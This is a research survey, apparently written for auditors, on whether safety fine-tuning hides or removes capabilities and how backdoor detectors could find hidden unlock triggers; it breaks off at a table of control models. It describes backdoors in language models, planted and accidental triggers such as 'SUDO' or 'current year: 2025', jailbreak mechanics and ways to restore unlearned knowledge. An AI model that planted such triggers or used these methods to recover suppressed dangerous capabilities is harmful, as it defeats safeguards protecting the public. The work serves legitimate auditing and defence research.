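# Using backdoor detection tools to tell whether safety fine-tuning has hidden or removed a capability

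## Backdoors, safety fine-tuning, and the difference between hiding and removing a capability

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to stop a large language model from producing harmful output. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests that its developers judge harmful, and unlearning, which aims to remove chosen knowledge from the model while keeping the rest. Backdoor detection developed separately, in computer security, as the search for planted behaviour that a model shows only when given a particular input. A model that has stopped doing something after safety fine-tuning may have lost the ability, or may still have it but not show it under some condition. Backdoor detection is relevant because it looks for hidden conditions.

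### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it does this computation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model as a long list of matrices of these numbers. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the training text.

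Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network's layers compute as they process a particular piece of text. They change with every word, unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt. At each layer, the activations for one token form a vector, usually with thousands of entries, and researchers often find that a direction in the space of these vectors corresponds to a recognisable property of the text.

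Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a small, chosen set of examples. An auditor who has both the tuned model and its base model can subtract the base weights from the tuned weights. This weight difference contains every change the fine-tuning made, but it doesn't show what each change does, and Khilar notes that most of it relates to the ordinary task.

### A backdoor and its parts

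Suppose a chat model refuses to write a phishing email. Someone then fine-tunes it to keep refusing harmful requests unless they contain the word SUDO, in which case it answers in full. The model now has a backdoor, which is a behaviour that somebody adds by training the model or editing its weights, and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. Here the trigger is the word SUDO, and the payload is compliance with the harmful request. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists both among the forms that researchers have studied. It also lists triggers such as the topic of a prompt or a reference to events after the model's training ended, and payloads such as a fixed reply or a habit of steering answers toward some subject.

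The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the payload appears when the tester adds a candidate trigger. If 200 harmful requests with SUDO in front yield 190 full answers, the rate is 95 percent. In Khilar's worked example the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the payload is agreement with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. A working backdoor of this kind has a rate near 1.00, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 0.88, where it was before. (Writers on jailbreaks use the same term for the share of harmful requests that get past a model's refusals by any means at all, so figures from the two literatures do not compare.)

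Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find the phrase. The tokeniser splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about six quintillion possible sequences of that length.

### What safety fine-tuning pushes a model to do

In supervised refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and train the model to make those refusals more probable. This training lowers the probability of the harmful answer only by raising the probability of the refusal.

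Preference methods use comparisons between answers. *RISA* (2026) summarises how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developers started with demonstrations, fitted a reward model to rankings of the model's outputs, and then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

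The choice among such methods affects the model's internals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of eight to nine billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using plain imitation, imitation with written-out reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B complied 65.5 percent of the time before this training, 34.3 percent after plain imitation, 6.7 percent after imitation with reasoning, and 1.2 percent after ORPO. They also computed each model's refusal direction, the direction in activation space along which refused and answered requests differ. The directions moved away from the base model's and from one another, with those of the reasoning-trained models furthest apart. Two models that refuse the same request may therefore do so through different internal mechanisms, which is a problem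 for any tool designed to detect only one form of refusal.

Unlearning methods start from a forget set, which is text that stands for the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, on which the model should stay as it was. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs the training loss backwards on the forget set and can easily wreck the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is its tamer successor. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe it as an adaptation of DPO that keeps only the rejected answers. For a forget-set answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the loss is

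$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the tuned and the original model and $\beta$ controls the smoothness. The loss falls as the tuned model makes the answer less likely than the original did. Once the answer is rare the curve flattens and the push fades, which limits the wider damage.

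Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on activations instead of outputs. In the form that Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give, it minimises, on average over the two sets,

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the tuned and the original model at a chosen layer, $x_f$ is forget-set text, $x_r$ is retain-set text, $u$ is a fixed random vector, $c$ sets its length and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Training moves the activations on forget-set text toward the scaled random vector, which has no meaning, and keeps the activations on retain-set text close to the original model's.

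*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which push the model's internal representation of a harmful answer to be at right angles to the original model's, so that generation breaks down partway. Zou and colleagues contrast this with refusal training, which in their view leaves the harmful states within reach of anyone who gets past the refusal.

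Each of these objectives rewards different outputs or activations on a sample of text, and none includes a term for whether the knowledge is still in the weights. The optimiser can therefore make any change to the weights that produces those outputs or activations.

### Suppression, removal and the low test score

A suppressed capability is still in the weights but does not appear in ordinary use, while a removed capability is gone, so regaining it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

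Removal is judged by how much effort it takes to recover the capability, because a stricter test is usually impractical. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Retraining a large model this way is too expensive, and for a capability such as virology, nobody can list all the documents it came from. At moderate scale, however, researchers can build a model that never learned the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did so with models of 6.9 billion parameters by filtering text on dual-use biology out of the training data. Such a model gives some idea of what a model without the capability looks like.

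A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is equally consistent with suppression and removal of that knowledge. The standard example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are closely related to dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. The model Zephyr-7B answered 65.5 percent of the biology questions correctly. After contrastive unlearn tuning, a forerunner of RMU, it answered 29.3 percent correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 58.5 to 57.0.

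Two different models could produce that score of 29.3. One has lost the facts about viruses and is guessing. The other still has the facts, but its early layers detect that the text concerns dangerous biology and disrupt the later processing, so none of the four letters stands out and it also guesses. Adding more questions to the test would not help, because they would all be about dangerous biology and so would all meet the suppressing condition, the feature of an input that makes a safety-tuned model refuse or fail. An output test could distinguish the two models only with an input that requires the knowledge but does not meet the condition, and nobody knows in advance what that input looks like.

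Li and colleagues wrote that an unlearned model might keep the knowledge and refuse to answer, so they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the tuning had done more than mask the knowledge. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. If the tuning scrambles activations whenever the topic comes up, the probe gets the same scrambled input as the output layer. A probe also can't detect facts that sit unused in the weights. Shankar and colleagues report that later researchers brought the scores of unlearned models back up.

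A lower score is also not always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the forget set would still get some answers partly right from general knowledge, while a blanket refusal drives the usual measure of overlap with the correct answer toward zero. The refusing model therefore scores better, even though it is further from the real target, which is to behave like the retrained model. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly argues that, in models that handle images as well as text, a method can pass by inventing false answers or hiding intact knowledge behind a refusal if the only criterion is that the answer disappears.

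### Where the surveys draw the line

Two surveys sort unlearning methods by intention but label some of the same algorithms differently. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, because these methods try to reverse the effect of training, and class RMU and training on "I don't know" answers as attempts at suppression. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, and methods that distort activations as obfuscation.

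This matters less than it might, because Ren and colleagues argue that methods meant to remove a capability mostly suppress it in practice. They say the tuned model treats forget-set text as a signal to act ignorant, which sounds much like a backdoor. There was never much doubt that refusal training suppresses capabilities rather than removing them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes safety training as leaving capabilities in place and teaching the model to use them selectively.

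Shankar and colleagues replace the two-way split with three levels and tie each to an attacker. Behavioural suppression holds against somebody who only types ordinary prompts. Attenuation of the internal representations makes an attack harder for somebody who also knows the model's architecture and the unlearning method. Only true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model trained without the forget set, holds against somebody with the weights. None of the method families they review achieves it. This is a high standard, and a method that fails to meet it may leave a great deal of the knowledge in place or very little.

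Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, accept either suppression or removal as the goal, provided that the system can no longer express or use the knowledge. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, hold that neither a refusal nor a change in the parameters establishes removal by itself, and that a claim is justified only to the extent that completed tests support it. This last position is the most useful for an auditor because it does not depend on the developer's intent.

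### Why the answer matters

Suppression may be enough for a model that people reach only through a company's servers, because the company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Ren and colleagues think suppression will often be enough in commercial products. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone can then modify the model, as O'Brien and colleagues stress, and nobody can recall the copies. Other people may therefore be able to restore a capability that was only suppressed.

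The difference between hiding and removing a capability also matters for claims in safety reports. O'Brien and colleagues collect several from 2025. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI chose as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. If a developer later reports that safety tuning has dealt with such a capability, this could mean that the model declines to help or that it does not know how. The second claim is much stronger, and a low benchmark score supports little more than the first. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. Li and colleagues wrote that unlearned models, even when jailbroken, "lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user needs. Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as removing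 a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, although the training reroutes activations.

### The families of backdoor detector

Backdoor detectors might help with the stronger claim, because they look for a condition that the auditor does not know beforehand. Researchers developed them for planted backdoors, and the main families are these:

- Input search, or trigger inversion, starts from the model and a suspected payload and optimises an input until the payload appears, so the auditor has to know or guess the payload, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note.
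- Data-leakage methods exploit memorisation: Microsoft found that prompting a backdoored model with the formatting tokens of its chat template can make it reproduce fragments of the examples that poisoned it, including the trigger.
- Activation statistics run a body of examples through the model and look for a small group that it processed differently, which may show as a trace along the main directions of variation (a spectral signature) or as a cluster of its own (activation clustering).
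- Weight comparison takes the weight difference between the tuned model and its base and looks in it for directions tied to particular tokens or topics, in Khilar's version without running the suspect model at all.

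## When refusal training and unlearning have the form of a backdoor

A backdoored model follows one policy when the trigger is in the input and another when it isn't. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The probability of an output $y$ is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{payload}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } t(x)=1\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{ordinary}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } t(x)=0\end{cases}$$

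A safety-tuned model fits the same template. Let $g(x)$ be 1 when the input meets the suppressing condition, and let $\pi_0$ be the original model's policy, as before. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{block}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\[2pt] \pi_0(y\mid x) & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

After refusal training, $g$ picks out requests that look harmful, and $\pi_{\text{block}}$ puts nearly all its probability on refusals. After unlearning, $g$ picks out text about the forgotten subject, and $\pi_{\text{block}}$ produces wrong answers, "I don't know" responses or gibberish, depending on the method.

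An unlock trigger adds an exception to the suppressing condition. If $k(x)$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the model blocks only when $g(x)=1$ and $k(x)=0$, and otherwise behaves like the original. For example, a request for a phishing email meets the suppressing condition in the SUDO model, so the model blocks it unless the request includes the word SUDO.

The developer chose the suppressing condition $g$ and can state it, at least roughly. An auditor who finds that an unlearned model can't answer virology questions has found only what the developer intended. The unlock trigger $k$ is undisclosed, either because someone planted it secretly or because it arose by accident in training and nobody knows about it. Backdoor detectors are of interest here mainly for searching for $k$, since $g$ is more or less public.

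The notation has two weaknesses. First, any model fits this form for any choice of $t$, even "the input contains the letter q", so the formula is informative only when the behaviour on the two sides differs sharply and the difference depends on $t$. Second, it describes only outputs. Two models with identical branches can differ in whether the tuned weights could still produce $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ on inputs where $g(x)=1$, which is the difference between suppressing a capability and removing it.

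### The condition that refusal training teaches

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective of refusal training as a weighted sum over two datasets:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\sum_{i}\ell(x_h^i,\,y_r^i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell(x_b^j,\,y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request with a refusal $y_r$, $x_b$ is a benign request with a helpful answer $y_a$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Someone planting a backdoor by fine-tuning would minimise a sum of the same form, with triggered inputs and payloads in the first term and clean examples in the second.

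The developer means the condition to be "this request is harmful", but the model learns whatever features of the first dataset predict a refusal. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the harmless remainder, which they call "refusal triggers". For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. In the terms used here, these triggers are an unintended part of the suppressing condition.

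They then fine-tuned an existing version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed. Before this training, the model refused 3.6 percent of the sanitised requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When benign examples carried 80 percent of the training weight, it still refused 71.4 percent. As the researchers reworded the requests to be less and less like the originals, the rate fell to 70.6, then 64.3, then 45.4 percent. The last rewording asks only how to obtain documents safely in an office.

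So $g$ is often better described by a value between 0 and 1 than by either 0 or 1. A search for a particular word that triggers refusal would miss most of this variation. In a separate experiment on Llama-2, the benign requests that the model refused had internal activations closer to those of the sanitised requests than the benign requests it answered did.

Developers can narrow the condition once they know about it. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 generic benign examples with 248 built from the sanitised requests, the Llama-3 model's refusals on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.8 percent to 1.0 percent. But its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent on one benchmark. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in the training answers can also make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when those openings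 contain no refusal.

An auditor should therefore distinguish the condition the developer intended from the one the model acquired. The acquired condition has to be found by testing, and it will usually be broader and less sharply defined than the intended one.

### Unlearning as data poisoning

The most explicit case for treating unlearning as a backdoor comes from Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. In an ordinary poisoning attack, the attacker takes some training examples, inserts a trigger into the inputs and replaces the correct outputs with the payload. Dang and colleagues describe unlearning in the same steps:

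- The forget set takes the place of the poisoned data.
- Nobody needs to insert a trigger, because forget-set text already contains distinctive words. They call these forget-tokens.
- The training target replaces the activations that the original model would have had. In RMU the replacement is the random vector $u$ scaled by $c$, and this is the payload.
- The retain set takes the place of the clean data, and the retain term acts as a defence that limits how far the damage spreads.

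The two terms of the RMU loss then correspond to the poisoned and clean parts of an attacker's training objective. The model learns to associate certain words with meaningless activations, but Dang and colleagues add that it acquires no new malicious ability.

Preference methods such as NPO have no random vector, so the analogy needs another step. Suppose that a small random disturbance $v$, with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in every direction, hits the activation $z$ of a forget-set example. Expanding the loss $\ell$ to second order and averaging over $v$ gives

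$$\mathbb E_v\big[\ell(z+v)\big]\approx \ell(z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2\ell(z)$$

The first-order term averages to zero. If the loss curves upward around $z$, the remaining term is positive, so random noise makes the forget-set answer less likely. Preference methods train the model directly to make that answer less likely, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the two families of methods are close to equivalent.

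The weakest step in the framework is the inference that unlearning acts like noise because it raises the loss. Other changes could raise the loss without resembling noise, and RMU's target is a fixed vector that is neither small nor centred on zero. The paper does offer some evidence that unlearning acts like noise. After both kinds of unlearning, one of the middle layers became much less sensitive to added noise, as expected if the layer already behaves as though its input were noisy. But the experiment with forget-tokens is stronger evidence for the framework.

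### One forget-token in an exam question

The researchers applied nine unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, three variants of representation misdirection and six preference methods, using the biology and cybersecurity text that accompanies WMDP as the forget set. They then replaced one wrong option in each question of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. (A sample prompt in their appendix has "SARS-CoV-19", presumably a slip.) For example, one anatomy question is about the effects of a lesion that compresses the facial nerve where it leaves the skull, and its options now include "SARS-CoV-2" as well as the correct answer.

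This edit should make the exam slightly easier. It slightly raised the original model's accuracy but lowered the unlearned models' accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy for a few of the models. RNA is a remedy that Dang and colleagues propose.

| Model | WMDP (biology and cyber) | MMLU | MMLU with the forget-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
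| RMU with RNA | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO (KL retain loss) | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| DPO (squared-error retain loss) | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 |
| DPO with RNA | 29.2 | 53.0 | 56.0 |

Dang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 23.3 percent of the original model's accuracy for representation methods and 43.3 percent for preference methods. The accuracies in their main table give average falls of about 13 and 26 percentage points. (They also imply a relative fall of about 22 percent for the representation methods, a little less than the stated average.) The effect is large even in percentage points. The DPO model in the table answers more than half of the ordinary questions correctly but drops to the level of guessing when a virus appears among the options.

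The forget-token behaves like a trigger, but so do other phrases from the forget set. These phrases lowered accuracy more when they more closely resembled the document they came from. For RMU, longer phrases also had a larger effect. Accuracy was 52.7 percent with two-word phrases and 41.8 percent with sixteen-word phrases. As with refusal, the trigger condition seems to be a range of related meanings, which some words match more closely than others.

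The experiment can't establish whether the model still knows any virology, because the anatomy question doesn't require it. A model that had lost every fact about viruses, and had also learned to scramble its activations when a virus is named, would fail the altered exam in the same way. The altered exam alone therefore does not support the claim in Dang and colleagues' abstract that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase target knowledge".

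Other parts of their work do give evidence of suppression. Training changed only three of the model's layers, so whatever the other layers stored is still there. In an appendix, they also compared the activations of the unlearned and original models, extracted the direction that separated them at each layer, and deleted it from the unlearned model. This raised the RMU model's biology score from 28.0 to 64.0 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for the original. The recovery is strong evidence of suppression, and the test directly measures the knowledge that was supposed to be forgotten.

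Random noise augmentation (RNA), the remedy in the table, adds a little random noise to the activations that the model must reproduce on retain-set text, which makes the model less sensitive to stray forget-tokens. Averaged over the methods, RNA recovered 66.3 percent of the lost accuracy for representation methods and 51.7 percent for preference methods, while the WMDP scores stayed low. But the models trained with RNA regained the forgotten knowledge faster in relearning tests, so a weaker trigger did not mean that more of the knowledge had been removed.

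### Wrappers

The idea that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it is older than this framework. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied it in models small enough to examine internally. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count how often letters such as "a" occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only "b". Each fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a's, so a model could do well by counting a's as before and adding one.

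The fine-tuned model appeared to do roughly that. It lost its accuracy at the old task, counting a's, but when the researchers deleted the 5 to 15 neurons whose removal most improved its counting, the old skill came back and the new one declined. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain, Kirk and colleagues call the added piece a "wrapper", a small local change on top of an otherwise intact ability.

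They also ran an experiment closer to safety tuning. They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then fine-tuned them not to write stories with a plot twist. To test whether the ability was gone, they trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a control that had never seen a twist in its original training. The cleanest comparison is with a fine-tuned model that, like the control, started with twists in 12 percent of its stories. After 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 56 percent of the fine-tuned model's stories and 31 percent of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44 percent, and after 3,000 the control had caught up.

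This is the right design for the question because it measures recovery against a model that never had the ability. However, the percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about sixteen stories. The results also depended on the learning rate. Small rates left the old computation almost untouched, while larger ones sometimes changed it.

A second study applied the idea to safety tuning proper. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language in which a request combines a task with an object, and in which neither is unsafe by itself. Designing a bicycle is fine and so is giving the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small models on it with supervised refusals, DPO and a form of unlearning, and looked at the weight difference $\Delta W$ in the later layers.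 For an activation $a$ entering such a layer,

$$W_{\text{tuned}}\,a = W_0\,a+\Delta W\,a$$

where $W_0$ is the weight matrix before safety tuning. They found that $\Delta W\,a$ was close to zero for safe requests and much larger for unsafe ones. What it added pointed mostly in directions that $W_0$ could not produce, so the unsafe requests ended up in a cluster of their own. This is the two-branch policy again, at the level of a single matrix: the original computation still runs, and for some inputs the layer adds a second signal to it.

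The researchers use this to explain why jailbreaks work. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe requests, so $\Delta W$ hardly acted on them and the model responded as it would to a safe request. Under one DPO setting, the most effective kind of artificial jailbreak worked 97.2 percent of the time and the least effective 31.5 percent. In the models trained with supervised refusals, scaling $\Delta W$ up beyond its trained size made them harder to jailbreak without changing their behaviour on safe requests.

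They repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and saw similar patterns. For these models, they took the difference between the pretrained model and the released chat model, which includes all the changes Meta made between the two, not only safety tuning.

Both studies used models that are now old, but later work on larger models has mostly supported them. Dang and colleagues list reports of unlearned knowledge returning after relearning, after fine-tuning on unrelated text, and after quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. The quantisation result is striking because quantisation involves no training. But Nguyen and colleagues found that different training methods produce different refusal directions, so refusal training probably doesn't always add the same wrapper. A wrapper is a sensible default assumption for a model that has had light safety tuning,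 but claims about heavier training need their own evidence.

### Four cases

A model that fails at or refuses tasks on a dangerous subject could be in any of four conditions, which differ in whether the weights still contain the capability and which inputs, if any, can elicit it.

| Case | Capability in the weights | Inputs that restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | No | None |
| Suppression on an open condition | Yes | None that anyone can find; changes to weights or activations may work |
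| Suppression with accidental unlocks | Yes | Inputs that nobody chose, such as jailbreaks |
| Suppression with a planted unlock | Yes | An input that somebody chose and kept secret |

"Open" here means that the condition is a stated one, such as a topic, with no secret exception to it.

*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes models that unlearned the Harry Potter books by NPO or RMU, some with a deliberately planted backdoor and some without. Both kinds fail when asked which class Professor McGonagall taught. When the phrase "current year: 2025" comes before the question, the backdoored models answer correctly (Transfiguration), while the normally unlearned ones still fail. Anyone who tested a backdoored model with only ordinary questions would conclude that the unlearning had worked.

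Accidental unlocks are probably much more common than deliberate ones, since every successful jailbreak of a refusal-trained model is one. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe finding accidental unlocks while looking for planted ones. They had poisoned several models so that a chosen trigger would switch off refusals, then tried a list of candidate triggers and 12,000 random vocabulary tokens on each model. In most models the planted trigger scored near the top, but many unplanted tokens also had high attack success rates. In Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The researchers suspect that crude poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so a normally tuned model may have far fewer such tokens.

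Accidental and planted unlocks can look the same from outside, since both are inputs that make the model answer. They differ in who can use them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 theoretical paper, draws this distinction for classifiers. Anyone may find and exploit a natural weakness, but the backdoors the paper constructs work only for someone who holds a secret key. It also shows that a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. An auditor who finds an unlock therefore knows that the capability survives, but would need to know something about the model's history to tell whether anybody meant it to be reachable.

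The cases also show why finding a trigger doesn't establish that a capability survives. A model that never learned virology could be trained to produce nonsense whenever a virus is mentioned. It would then have a trigger but no hidden knowledge of virology. A detector that reported abnormal behavior on virus names would be correct, but anyone who inferred hidden knowledge from that report would be mistaken. The altered MMLU questions have the same limitation.

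Suppression also doesn't need a discrete trigger. The refusals that Xue and colleagues measured faded gradually as the requests changed, and no single word turned them on. The TinyStories models are a more extreme example, because they had learned not to write twists in general, and no special input set off the avoidance. They still recovered the ability faster than the control. Such a model has no trigger for a detector to find, even though it still has the capability.

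A successful trigger search is therefore more conclusive than a failed one. If an input makes the model answer new questions on the subject correctly, and the input doesn't contain the answers, then training hasn't removed the capability. If the search finds nothing, the model may have lost the capability, it may be suppressing it on an open condition, or the search may have missed an input that unlocks it.

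### Harmless conditionals

A more basic objection to using backdoor detectors is that language models are full of conditional behaviour. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and that this is mechanically not very different from a backdoor. A model contains so many such conditionals that a search for arbitrary ones would return mostly false alarms. Hughes and colleagues conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do.

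Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, had made a similar argument about image classifiers. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to call other animals cats when they wore hats. The hat worked as a trigger, but the altered images were still correctly labeled pictures of cats, so a detector has no obvious basis for flagging them. Triggers can also arise without anyone altering the data. A tennis ball in the corner of a photograph can push a standard classifier toward the answer "tennis ball" because of how the training photographs for that class happened to look. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports such unplanted backdoors in several image classifiers and in a downloaded language model.

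Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature, and that every defence makes such assumptions whether or not it states them. Some assume that poisoned examples look different internally, others that the trigger is small. Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more of them:

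$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is the average output on held-out examples with the feature $\phi$ when the training set contains $k$ others that have it. (This $g$ has nothing to do with the suppressing condition above.)

That assumption would probably mislead the auditor of a safety-tuned model. The strongest feature in a refusal dataset is likely to be harmfulness, or the wording that goes with it, because every example that has it ends in a refusal. The detector would then flag the suppressing condition, which the developer added on purpose, while an accidental or planted unlock might be a far weaker feature.

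A conditional is not a finding by itself, as the objection says, but the objection is weaker here than in the general search for backdoors because the auditor of a safety-tuned model already knows which payload to look for. The developer has said which capability the training was meant to suppress, so the auditor can ignore any conditional that does not restore it. This meets the requirement that Hughes and colleagues set, at least for unlock triggers. Knowing the suppressed capability would not help with a backdoor that did something else, such as praising a particular company.

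An auditor who knows the payload still has to establish whether the input did anything unusual. "Respond Spanish:" asks for Spanish, so any comparable model would comply. By contrast, a statement that the current year is 2025 is irrelevant to what Professor McGonagall taught, and models that had unlearned the same books without the backdoor still failed when given it. This comparison makes the phrase evidence of a planted unlock, but an auditor can make the comparison only with a suitable control model.

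## What to gather before the audit: access, control models and models with planted triggers

The Harry Potter comparison worked because the researchers had built every model in it. An auditor usually receives a single model that somebody else tuned, so before testing, the auditor has to find out which tools will work with the available files and which comparison models are worth building.

### What each family of tools needs

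| Tool family | Suspect's weights | Base model | Clean fine-tunes | Tuning data | Named behaviour of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input search (trigger inversion) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leaked-data scanning | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weight comparison, ranking tokens | Yes | Yes | About five | No | No |
| Weight comparison, watching directions | Yes | Yes | No | No, but ordinary chat text | No |
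| Relearning test | Yes | As a ceiling | No | No, but examples of the task | Yes |

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of deliberately backdoored models, makes the assumptions in the first row. Its defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model and can't be sure that the model is poisoned.

Microsoft's scanner for leaked training data needs even less. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use only the model's own files and don't need to know the payload, but they assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. Unlearning methods such as RMU train on activations instead, so it is unclear how well the scanner would work on an unlock trigger planted during unlearning.

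The activation methods in the third row need the tuning data because they look for a poisoned minority within it, and they can fail when that minority is too small. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined the two main directions of variation in the activations of a model with a planted unlock trigger. These directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10.

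Their own method compares weights, and it needs the base model and some ordinary conversations that show what normal activations look like. When they analysed the tuned weights without the base model, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

An outside auditor who has only the released weights can use leaked-data scanning, input search and relearning tests. Input search requires the auditor to name a target behaviour, which for safety tuning is the suppressed capability. If the developer has also published the base model, the auditor can compare the two models' weights. Spectral signatures and activation clustering require the tuning data, which few developers share.

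Results from TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community that began in 2019, give some idea of how much this loss matters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that weight analysis worked best on small models with a set of reference models for comparison, and much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The outside auditor can therefore still use one of the better methods, although the report also describes the number of possible text inputs to a large language model as an unsolved problem for detection.

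### Controls with known answers

A detector returns a score or a candidate phrase, and a score from one model of unknown history is hard to interpret. For example, Khilar's method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it, and a trigger token should rank near the top. But the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78, so most of the raw ranking reflected the base model rather than any backdoor. The method recovered triggers only after Khilar scored each token against its average over several clean fine-tunes.

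An audit of safety tuning needs four kinds of control: the untuned base model, a clean control (safety-tuned with no planted trigger), a safety-tuned model with a planted unlock trigger, and a model that never learned the capability. One experiment in *Forgetting to Forget* includes the first three. The researchers unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B in the normal way, then made versions that would recover the knowledge when a chosen phrase appeared. The table gives percent accuracy.

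| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP biology with the phrase | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 67.14 | 65.62 | 58.48 | 38.56 |
| RMU | 30.50 | 31.55 | 57.46 | 39.66 |
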